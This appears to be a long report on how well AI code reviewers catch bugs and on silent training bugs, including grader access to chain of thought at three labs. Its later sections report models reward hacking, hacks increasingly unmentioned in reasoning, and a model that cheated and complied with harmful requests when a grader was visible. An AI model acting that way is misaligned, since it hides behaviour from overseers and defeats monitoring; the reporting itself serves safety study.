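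Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions that models had written. When they used a program to insert small bugs into correct functions that it had accepted, one per function, it rejected at least 88% of them. It also rejected 21% of the correct Java functions after a rewrite that didn't change what they did, so it had some tendency to reject unfamiliar code. Even allowing for this, planted bugs were much easier to spot than natural ones. A reviewer's score on planted bugs is therefore likely to greatly overstate how well it catches natural ones.

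The models also differ in how strict they are. In BOBA-Bench, all ten models reviewed the same changes with the same tools, but Opus 4.8 accepted 95% of the wrong ones and GPT-6 Astra accepted 40%. The same model can be stricter in one programming language than in another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of correct functions in Java and 54% in Python.

Small differences in set-up can also matter. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier paper, used the same benchmarks. With a prompt that asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o accepted 52% of the correct HumanEval solutions in that paper and 74% in the later one. A single measured rate of false rejection is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will reject correct code with a team's own prompt.

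The share of wrong code in a study affects its results, even if the reviewer behaves the same way. The 2025 paper used only correct code, so it could show that models were too strict but not that they were too lenient. A reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 100% there and 50% in BOBA-Bench. If only 10% of changes were wrong, Opus 5.5 would be right about 85% of the time, while a reviewer that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time.

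A reviewer can also notice a bug and still accept the change. Claude Opus 5 found most of the known bugs in CRBugBench, but rejected only about 11% of the wrong changes in BOBA-Bench. The results aren't directly comparable because the bugs differ, but so do the tasks. In CRBugBench, the model could list several concerns and needed only one to be right. To reject a change, it has to decide that at least one of its concerns is both serious and correct. A list of specific concerns may therefore be more useful than a verdict, if someone can check them with little effort.

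### Remedies

In a 2025 paper, Jin and Chen tried two prompts that made the model compare code and description more carefully. One had it list the code's requirements and check each one. The other had it describe the required and actual behavior separately, then compare them. With the second prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of correct HumanEval solutions, up from 52%. Other results were weaker, and Gemini did slightly worse on one of the three benchmarks. Because Jin and Chen tested no faulty code, their results can't show whether the prompts made the models more accurate or only more lenient.

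Their 2026 paper tests a way to correct false rejections. When a reviewer rejects a solution and proposes a fix, a program runs both versions on the same tests. If both pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary and the program overturns the rejection. Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 55% to 16%, while the share of wrong code accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points on any benchmark. However, the program relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and a team with tests that good would have little need for the reviewer's verdict. The method would probably help less with weaker tests.

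Whenever an agent's change failed the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code before the next request in the chain. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. But the repairs sometimes caused damage, and the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 points.

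In a related experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired more of its mistakes when the feedback was more specific. It repaired 30% after one message that didn't name the failing tests and 46% after one that did. Without the test names, reaching 46% took about three rounds of feedback. Starting a new conversation without feedback didn't help.

In another experiment, with 100 chains, the checker caught every real failure but also rejected some correct changes at random. These false alarms did surprisingly little damage.

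| Chains completed, out of 100 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| No checker | 49 | 44 |
| Checker with no false alarms | 64 | 60 |
| One correct change in ten rejected | 64 | 58 |
| One correct change in two rejected | 53 | 47 |

The agent left the code working after about 98% of the false alarms. The main problem was wasted effort. When the checker rejected half of the correct changes, responding to false alarms took about a third of all model calls.

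An AI reviewer could therefore be useful even if it sometimes rejected correct code, as long as it caught most of the real mistakes. None of the ten models in the review experiment came close. The strict ones rejected about half of the correct changes, as did the worst checker in the table. But that checker caught every wrong change, while the strict models accepted 40% to 55% of them.

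## AI code review in use at companies

Most companies that use AI reviewers have them comment on changes and leave approval to people. These companies publish figures on how often the reviewers comment and how often developers respond, but rarely on how many defects still reach users. In the best independent field study, reverts did not become more common as AI review replaced much of the human review at one company, but reverts are a crude measure of subtle errors.

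### OpenAI's reviewer

By late 2025, an AI reviewer read every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories and more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues favoured precision over recall. In their formula for the value of a comment, a correct comment can have negative value if it only points out a typo in a private research notebook. Checking a comment can also take a long time. In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz said she had dismissed comments on her old code as wrong, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

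Developers can write instructions that set how much an AI reviewer reports, from only the most critical problems to everything. Reporting more raises recall, the share of real problems found, but lowers precision, the share of reports that are correct. A better model or more information can improve both. Experienced engineers judged comments from several versions of a reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Giving the reviewer access to the repository and letting it run code helped, and training a model specifically for review helped further.

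When OpenAI trains its coding models, it grades their code with a different model from the reviewer that developers use. False alarms matter less in training because nobody has to read them. The grader also has access to extra information about what the task requires, while the reviewer often has to infer what the author intended.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Those comments led to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was about equally effective on both kinds. The lower rate for Codex's code could mean that more of the reviewer's comments on it were wrong, or that people cared less about fixing code they hadn't written. OpenAI didn't publish the share of human-written pull requests that drew comments, so we can't tell from the 36% whether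 Codex's code had more problems.

### What an accepted comment shows

Other studies of how developers respond to AI reviewers report very different rates. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined feedback on CodeRabbit's reviews, and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined suggested code edits in 300 open-source projects. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied a review tool in industry.

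| Study | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Developers did not close the comment or mark it "Won't Fix" | 74% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, human pull requests | The author changed the code | 53% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex pull requests | The author changed the code | 46% |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | Developers changed the code or opened a ticket | 36% |
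| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | The suggested edit entered the project | 17% |

None of these rates measures the share of comments that identify real bugs. An author may accept a harmless suggestion because it is easier than arguing, especially when a coding agent makes the edit, as Codex often does at OpenAI. An accepted comment may also concern a name or a missing test rather than a defect. Authors sometimes accept wrong comments, and the resulting change can create a bug, as happened when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's correct contest solutions. In the open-source projects, adopted AI suggestions increased the code's length and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did.

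Developers can also be wrong to reject a comment, as Trębacz's mistake shows. CodeRabbit reported functional defects in 43% of its comments, and developers rejected 36% of those comments as invalid, probably some of them by mistake. An input on which the original code fails and the revised code works would be stronger evidence that a reported defect is real.

### Reviewing with less computation

A language model can spend more or less computation on a review, mainly by varying the length of its reasoning and the number of checks it runs. To measure the effect, Trębacz and colleagues collected serious bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported in OpenAI's code and that the code's authors had confirmed. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the code changes containing those bugs with different limits on computation. It found many of the bugs even with a small fraction of the computation used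 to write a change.

Recall was consistently lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the review limit shrank. Codex may already have fixed the errors that were easy to find, leaving those that take longer. The reviewer was also a version of the model that wrote the code, so in a quick review it may have repeated the assumptions behind the code. Alternatively, the two groups may have contained different kinds of bugs. Whatever the cause, a team that uses quick reviews to save money would probably miss a larger share of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code.

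An AI reviewer had found every bug in the test, so the results provide little evidence about bugs that AI reviewers always miss. Recall on all the bugs in the same code is therefore likely to be lower. New bugs that the reviewer found with more computation also couldn't count toward its score.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, a November 2026 experiment, avoids the first problem by using hidden tests. Three Claude models reviewed the 90 Django patches described earlier, 55 of which were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels. The models could run code, and only the effort setting changed between reviews.

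| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

High effort helped, although Sonnet's improvement could be due to chance. Opus did almost as well at medium effort as at high, and cost 20% less. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected a correct patch in only 27 of 315 reviews. AI agents wrote all the patches, so the experiment can't test whether effort matters more for AI-written code. In 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something the problem description didn't require. Without those patches, the benefit of high effort is no longer statistically clear.

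### Anthropic's reviewer

Anthropic's product uses far more computation. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes several agents that search a pull request for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. An Opus review in the Django experiment cost about 9 cents, but the patches were small and the set-up was simpler, so the price difference doesn't show how much more the expensive reviews find.

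Anthropic uses the product on nearly all of its own pull requests. The share receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% before it did so to 54% afterwards, but these figures don't measure how many of the comments prevented a failure. The reviewer found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. The averages were 7.5 and 0.5 issues per pull request, respectively.

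Large changes therefore had at most 7.5 reported issues per 1,000 lines, while small ones had at least 10. This may be because large changes contain more repetitive code, or because the reviewer misses more in them. CRBugBench also found lower recall on long changes.

Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it or accept one without checking it.

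In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have stopped the service from authenticating users. The reviewer flagged the change as critical, and the engineer fixed it before the merge and said they wouldn't have noticed the problem. In another case, the reviewer examined a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, and found an older bug in nearby code. A data type mismatch was silently erasing a store of encryption keys at every synchronization.

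### More code, and what staff think of it

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Anthropic thinks this figure is probably too low because its records miss some of Claude's work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had increased their output about fourfold, which Anthropic suspects is also too high.

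If the number of bugs per line stayed the same, a reviewer that caught a third of the bugs would still leave more than five times as many as there were in 2024.

Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Another copy of Claude judges a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session that produced a silent bug could easily count as a success, because the user wouldn't have known to correct it.

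### Replaying past incidents

Anthropic also tested its reviewer on the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. These bugs had passed the checks in use at the time, so the estimate is closer than most benchmark scores to the share $r$ in the break-even formula.

OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a similar test at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Engineers rebuilt pull requests that had contributed to incidents, had Codex review them, and asked the people responsible for each incident whether the comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined. The total was therefore around 50, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 35%.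 OpenAI published the result to promote its product.

Such tests can make a reviewer look better than it would have been at the time. Someone who knows what went wrong can recognize the cause in a vague warning that the code's author might have ignored. Developers can also adjust the reviewer's instructions until it catches the incidents they are testing. And if the files supplied to the reviewer include anything written after the incident, they may reveal the answer.

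A replay also leaves out the warnings on changes that caused no incidents. Suppose 15 of 3,000 changes cause incidents, and the reviewer gives serious warnings on a third of those and 10% of the rest. It warns about 5 of the harmful changes and about 299 others, so only one warning in 61 is about a change that caused an incident. A replay of only the 15 harmful changes would show a catch rate of 33% and no false alarms. Some of the other 299 warnings may point to real but less harmful bugs, but an engineer who sees that many warnings may ignore the important ones.

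A fairer test would mix the harmful changes with ordinary ones and restore each project to its state when the change was submitted. Engineers who didn't know which changes had failed would then decide whether each warning was strong enough to stop the merge.

These tests are harder than ordinary use in one respect, because they leave out the bugs the original reviewers caught. But they also leave out bugs that never caused an incident, including many silent ones.

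### A caching bug that passed every check

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, one of which had a subtle error in how the program handled Claude's earlier reasoning.

Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to the reasons for its earlier edits. To save money, Anthropic temporarily stores, or caches, text that the model has already processed. If the user is inactive for a while, the cache expires and the model has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour, which would make the first request after the break cheaper.

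The program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but after one long break it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. This was a silent bug because nothing crashed, but Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. Requests also stopped matching the cache because the conversation kept changing, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

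The change passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test would have exposed the bug only if it left a session idle for an hour, continued it for several turns, and checked what reasoning remained. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10, which was 15 days after it released the change.

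Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the faulty pull requests. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the repositories needed to understand the change, while Opus 4.6 did not. The company responded by letting its reviewer read additional repositories, which makes sense for a bug that involved several systems. But the test is one case, chosen because the reviewers had missed it, and the people who supplied the repositories already knew which ones mattered. The published result doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without those repositories.

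Another of the three changes contained no faulty code. Anthropic told Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words or fewer and its final answers to 100 words or fewer, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. A reviewer would have had little chance of predicting the drop from reading the instruction, so it had to be found by testing.

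### Defects after the merge

The best independent evidence on later defects comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

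By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. So even when a person reviewed a change, they had become more likely to approve it without comment.

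Despite this, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a pull request for a bug fix than for a new feature in the same repository. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Subtle errors in Foresight-SWE typically took months to fix, so a two-week window could miss such errors.

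Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. This could mean that more defects were escaping, or that AI had given developers time to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports. AI code writing and AI review also spread at the same time, so the effect of review can't be isolated.

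In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe RADAR, their company's system that can approve and merge some changes without a human reviewer. They report that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate.

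Most of this difference could come from how RADAR chooses changes. It accepts only those that follow fixed safety rules, have a low predicted risk and pass an AI review, and sends the rest to people. Meta's risk score can be very informative even without the AI reviewer. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate for the other 90% is about one-thirteenth of the riskiest group's, before any review. RADAR's results show that a company can automate approval of carefully selected changes with few visible failures, but they don't show that its AI reviewer catches more defects than people would.

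Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI later needed bug fixes, but they give no numbers or comparison group. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects. AI agents often sped up decisions, but most combinations of human and AI reviewers showed more warning signs than human review alone. These include changes of more than 500 lines and long exchanges between author and reviewer. They describe the review process rather than the defects it missed, and some may be due to the work that projects gave AI reviewers.

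None of these studies assigned AI review at random. A company could do this by having AI review a random half of its code changes and tracking all of the changes for six months or more. It would have to count bugs found through ordinary fixes as well as reverts and incidents.

### Relying on a clean review

An AI reviewer loses some of its benefit if people check code less carefully when it finds nothing. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it, which is the risk when an AI review finds nothing.

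Suppose that people working alone catch 50% of defects, and an AI reviewer catches 30%. If people still catch half of what the AI misses, the two together catch 65%. If people relax and catch only 20% of what the AI misses, the total is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%, which is worse than human review alone. In general, adding an AI reviewer with recall $a$ to people who alone have recall $h$ lowers the total when people's recall on the defects it misses falls below

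$$\frac{h-a}{1-a}.$$

In this example, the limit is 29%. The AI reviewer can't make the total worse if its recall is at least as high as people's was and authors fix what it reports.

In an experiment with 29 developers, almost all of them working professionals, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that an AI review can redirect attention. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, they planted problems in small programs and had developers review them without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. Developers given the complete list also believed that it came from an AI.

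The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Developers given either kind of review concentrated on the places it mentioned, while those working alone looked in more varied places. GPT-4's reviews helped developers report more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they reported. Developers saved no time even with the complete list, because they still had to understand and check each comment.

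GPT-4 is an old model, and a better reviewer might help people find more serious bugs. But the shift of attention also occurred with the complete list, so it doesn't depend on the model being weak. Every review in the experiment contained comments, so it didn't test what people do after a review with none.

Developers and companies already see signs that people rely on AI reviewers. Trębacz said in her talk that people at OpenAI had begun to treat the AI reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to release, although her team's measurements didn't yet show a large problem. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* worried that human reviewers would assume the bot had mentioned every issue.

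*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant question, 71% said that their reviews had shifted towards broader matters such as design and intent. Some interviewees were comfortable with this shift because they trusted AI to find lower-level defects. That division of work is risky for subtle errors, which often depend on a detail such as a list that code can read only once. Developers who used AI review also found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests, so AI review may not give them the extra time needed to check such details.

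In other fields, people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. A team could apply this to code review by hiding the AI's comments until the human reviewer has submitted their own. This would take more human time, so it would probably suit a few high-risk changes better than every pull request.

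## Silent bugs in model training and what has found them

A silent bug in training code can change what a model learns. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that code scoring a model's work during training could also read the model's reasoning, which was meant to stay out of the score. These bugs occurred at leading companies, but they are not evidence that AI-written code causes such bugs, because none of the accounts discussed here identifies who or what wrote the faulty code.

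### How reasoning gets into the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and a grader, which is a program or another model, scores the attempt. The score is the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. Each attempt is called an episode, and the software that sets the task and scores the attempt is called an environment.

Current models usually write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test. If a grader reads such a plan and lowers the score, the model can earn more reward either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the grader.

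It is easy to get this wrong, as in this hypothetical code:

```python
text = "\n".join(m.text for m in episode.messages)
reward = grader(task, text)
```

The code is correct as long as the list of messages contains only answers and tool output. If another team later stores the reasoning in the same list, the grader receives that too. The program doesn't crash, the scores still look sensible, and the faulty line isn't in the second team's diff.

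### Anthropic: three models affected

Anthropic disclosed in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the reward code in some environments access to the model's reasoning. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of which involved computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering problems.

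An exposed episode can be harmless. For example, a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever reasoning it receives. But in some cases the code that received the reasoning included preference models, which score a response by how good it seems, and anything in the text could affect that score. The reasoning therefore changed the reward in somewhere between zero and 8% of episodes.

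The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted through the training of at least three models. In describing the error, Anthropic gives no dates and doesn't say what revealed it. The company doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

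In another test, Anthropic researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase. The model solved mathematics problems just as well, so the exact wording didn't contain hidden information that helped it. This is only limited reassurance, because training with a grader that penalizes certain thoughts would lead a model to leave them out, and a paraphrase test can't detect omissions.

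Anthropic already had two checks on its training. Before training, it examines environments for tasks that a model could score well on without doing the work, and for instructions that don't match the scoring. These examinations found many faults but missed some. During training, automated monitors read the episodes. In a test on realistic examples of reward hacking, the monitors detected about 90% of the examples often enough to rate them as a severe issue. They were less reliable when the model did only the part of a task that would be graded.

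Both checks mainly cover what a task rewards and how the model behaves. Giving a grader too much text may not visibly change either, so a team could run both checks well and still miss this fault.

### OpenAI: a small share of a very large run

OpenAI found its bug by building a system that automatically detects when training has graded a model's reasoning, then running it on past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, assesses OpenAI's account of the incident in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood saw an early draft of that account, and OpenAI added information in response to Redwood's questions.

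In some of the training, the language models used as graders had access to the reasoning of the models they were scoring. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. Redwood's review doesn't say how long the fault lasted.

To check for damage, OpenAI compared rewards from graders that had access to the reasoning with rewards from graders that didn't, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much an observer can learn about a model's behavior from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI then retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the score was again unaffected.

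Redwood mostly agrees that the fault probably did little harm, and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. The remaining concern is about rare thoughts. Suppose the model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. They would make up

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

of all episodes, or about one in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through a slip in the multiplication.) A change this rare would barely affect the average reward or the monitorability score, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal.

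Whether it would learn this depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood guesses that a run might use ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected episodes, about 1.5 billion tokens would carry the wrong signal. That may be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly such pressure makes reasoning less informative.

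In OpenAI's own experiments on this question, various amounts of training on graded reasoning did not change the properties it measured. All but one experiment used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but notes that training may change others at a different speed. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the fault taught the models to suppress signs of harmful goals, or something similarly concerning.

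The fault could also affect later models, even after the code is fixed. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, so a new model could pick up the tendency to leave things out.

### Google: fewer mentions, more shortcuts

Google's case has the clearest measured effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Two of the starting values in the table are set to 100 because Google reports only relative changes.

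| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Hacking became more common, but anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the number the model left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 at the start to about 46 at the end. The number it mentioned openly fell only from 89 to 80.

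In a comparison run, Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, and hacking-related language stayed roughly constant throughout training. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change, but the evidence is only one pair of runs. The affected run was also small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't directly measure Gemini 4 Argon. The quoted passage describes the affected run as an existing one that Google analysed to estimate the effect of such training, but doesn't mention who noticed the fault or when.

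Google's result may differ from OpenAI's because the graders used the reasoning differently. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model that described one in its reasoning could lead the grader to lower its score. OpenAI's graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning. The share of exposed episodes is therefore a poor guide to the harm, since a fault in 1% of episodes could matter more than one in 8% if the exposed reasoning affects the grader's scores.

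Google now avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, according to a passage of the safety report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google also scans its training environments for weaknesses.

### Tasks that reward the wrong thing

A grader can also cause problems even when it reads only what it should. If a task is impossible as written, or its tests accept a wrong answer, the model may be able to earn reward only by cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find.

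The resulting model often cheated on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused harmful requests as usual. But it complied with some of them when the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. A developer who tested only ordinary conversations could therefore miss the behavior it had learned from the faulty environments.

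The researchers selected these environments because they were bad, so the experiment shows what many such faults can do together but not how much harm the usual number does.

### Whether AI wrote the faulty code

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so it could plausibly have written some of the code behind these incidents, but that doesn't show who wrote any particular line. Even if a model had written all three faults, three cases with no count of similar human mistakes for comparison couldn't show that models make them more often than people do.

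Redwood expects such faults to become more likely as companies hand more AI development to AI. It quotes colleagues who argue that models mainly optimize for whatever might be checked in training, and so seem likely to miss problems like these. This prediction concerns future work, but it fits the results of Foresight-SWE, where agents often missed defects that nobody had mentioned.

The same colleagues also blame company procedures. When many people write environments separately, each can make the same mistake, whether or not they use AI. A shared check on everything that enters training would help either way.

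### Searching what the grader received

OpenAI's scan shows the advantage of checking data instead of reading code. The rule that a grader must not receive the model's reasoning is simple enough for a program to test on every episode. A simple test would save the exact text sent to each grader and search it for passages from the reasoning. It would find the fault whichever file caused it, but it could miss reasoning that another program had summarized first.

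People can do the same check on a random sample. If a fault affects a share $p$ of episodes, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one affected episode is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of episodes affected | 50 sampled | 200 sampled | 1,000 sampled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% (Anthropic) | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 53% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% (hypothetical) | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

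One person could probably have found a fault as common as Anthropic's in an afternoon, if they had looked at the grader's exact input and known what it should not contain. Rare faults need an automated scan. Sampling a few episodes from every environment would work better than sampling from the whole run, because these faults tend to affect every episode in some environments and none in the others.

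Another test is to change the reasoning in an episode, keep the answer the same, and score the episode again. If the grader is a program that always gives the same score to the same input, any change in the reward proves that it is using the reasoning. A language model's scores for the same input can vary, so the change has to exceed that normal variation.

OpenAI's comparison of graders could have missed a small effect from seeing the reasoning. Redwood points out that two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly, and such a comparison couldn't rule out a 1% effect. Searching the grader's input can show that the reasoning was visible even when its effect is too small to measure.

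### Rules that a correct run obeys

Many other training faults break a rule that a program can check. For example, every weight the programmer meant to train should change after an update, and copies of the same weights on different GPUs should stay identical. Checking these rules doesn't require knowing what the final loss should be, which partly makes up for the lack of an oracle.

TrainCheck, a research tool from 2025, finds such rules automatically. It records runs of training programs that are known to work, infers which relations always hold, and checks them while a new program runs. Its developers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within a single training step. A person watching the loss might need hours or days to notice the same errors.

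The method can find only faults that break a rule it has learned. If all the example programs share a mistake, the method won't flag it. The method can also raise false alarms when a new program breaks a rule intentionally, for example by leaving some weights fixed.

### Comparing with a program that works

Comparing a program with a second one doesn't require anyone to write down rules. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Companies run models with specialized software such as vLLM and SGLang, which is faster than a plain implementation but much more complicated.

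A bug in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard benchmark by nearly 30% without raising an error or a warning. The model still wrote fluent text. When asked to total a restaurant order, it listed the cost of each item correctly but then added the wrong numbers. Developers pursued wrong explanations for months before finding that vLLM was misusing sliding window attention, which limits how far back in the text part of the model looks.

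Gu and colleagues collected 90 silent errors reported in the two systems and studied the 70 that developers had resolved.

| Cause | Share | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Serving framework | 30.6% | Faulty logic for handling several requests at once |
| Model implementation | 25.5% | Wrong parameters or wrong conversation format |
| GPU routines | 24.5% | An error in a fast routine for attention |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Rounding errors that build up |

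The last group contains no mistake in the program's logic, so a reviewer looking for one would find nothing. In about half of the cases, developers compared the faulty system with another one. This is slow because the two programs often divide the same calculation differently.

Ekka automates the comparison with language-model agents. Its reference is usually Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is slower but simpler. It works as follows:

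1. Run the same prompts through both programs and record the intermediate results.
2. Have an agent match the parts that do the same job. For example, vLLM does in one step a calculation that Transformers splits into three.
3. Have the agent write code that puts the matched results into the same shape.
4. Measure the difference at each part, and find the earliest one where it rises and stays high.

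Small differences are normal, because both programs usually store numbers at low precision. Ekka therefore also runs the reference at full precision and computes

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Here $X_T$ is the suspect program's result, and $X_R$ and $Y_R$ are the reference's results at low and full precision. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If rounding alone moves a result by 0.02 and the suspect program is off by 0.03, the ratio is about 1.5, which is probably harmless. If the next part has the same rounding error but the suspect program is off by 0.4, the ratio is 20, and the bug is probably there. Later parts will differ too, because they receive the wrong input.

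On a benchmark of real errors, Ekka named the right cause on the first attempt in 80% of cases and within five attempts in 88%. It was 24% to 34% more accurate than earlier systems. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the developers of vLLM and SGLang confirmed. A diagnosis cost about $30, which is very little for a bug that might otherwise take months to find, even if an engineer has to check several wrong suggestions.

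These results measure how well Ekka diagnoses an error after someone has noticed that the output is worse and supplied prompts that show it. Ekka targets only errors in the model implementation and the GPU routines, which account for half of the errors in the study. TTrace, the tool that Jiang and colleagues tested on the Megatron-LM bug, applies a similar comparison to training across many GPUs.

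### Two checks on the gradient-accumulation bug

Both approaches would have caught the bug in which Transformers averaged the losses of unequal micro-batches. The relevant rule is that splitting a batch must not change the gradient:

```python
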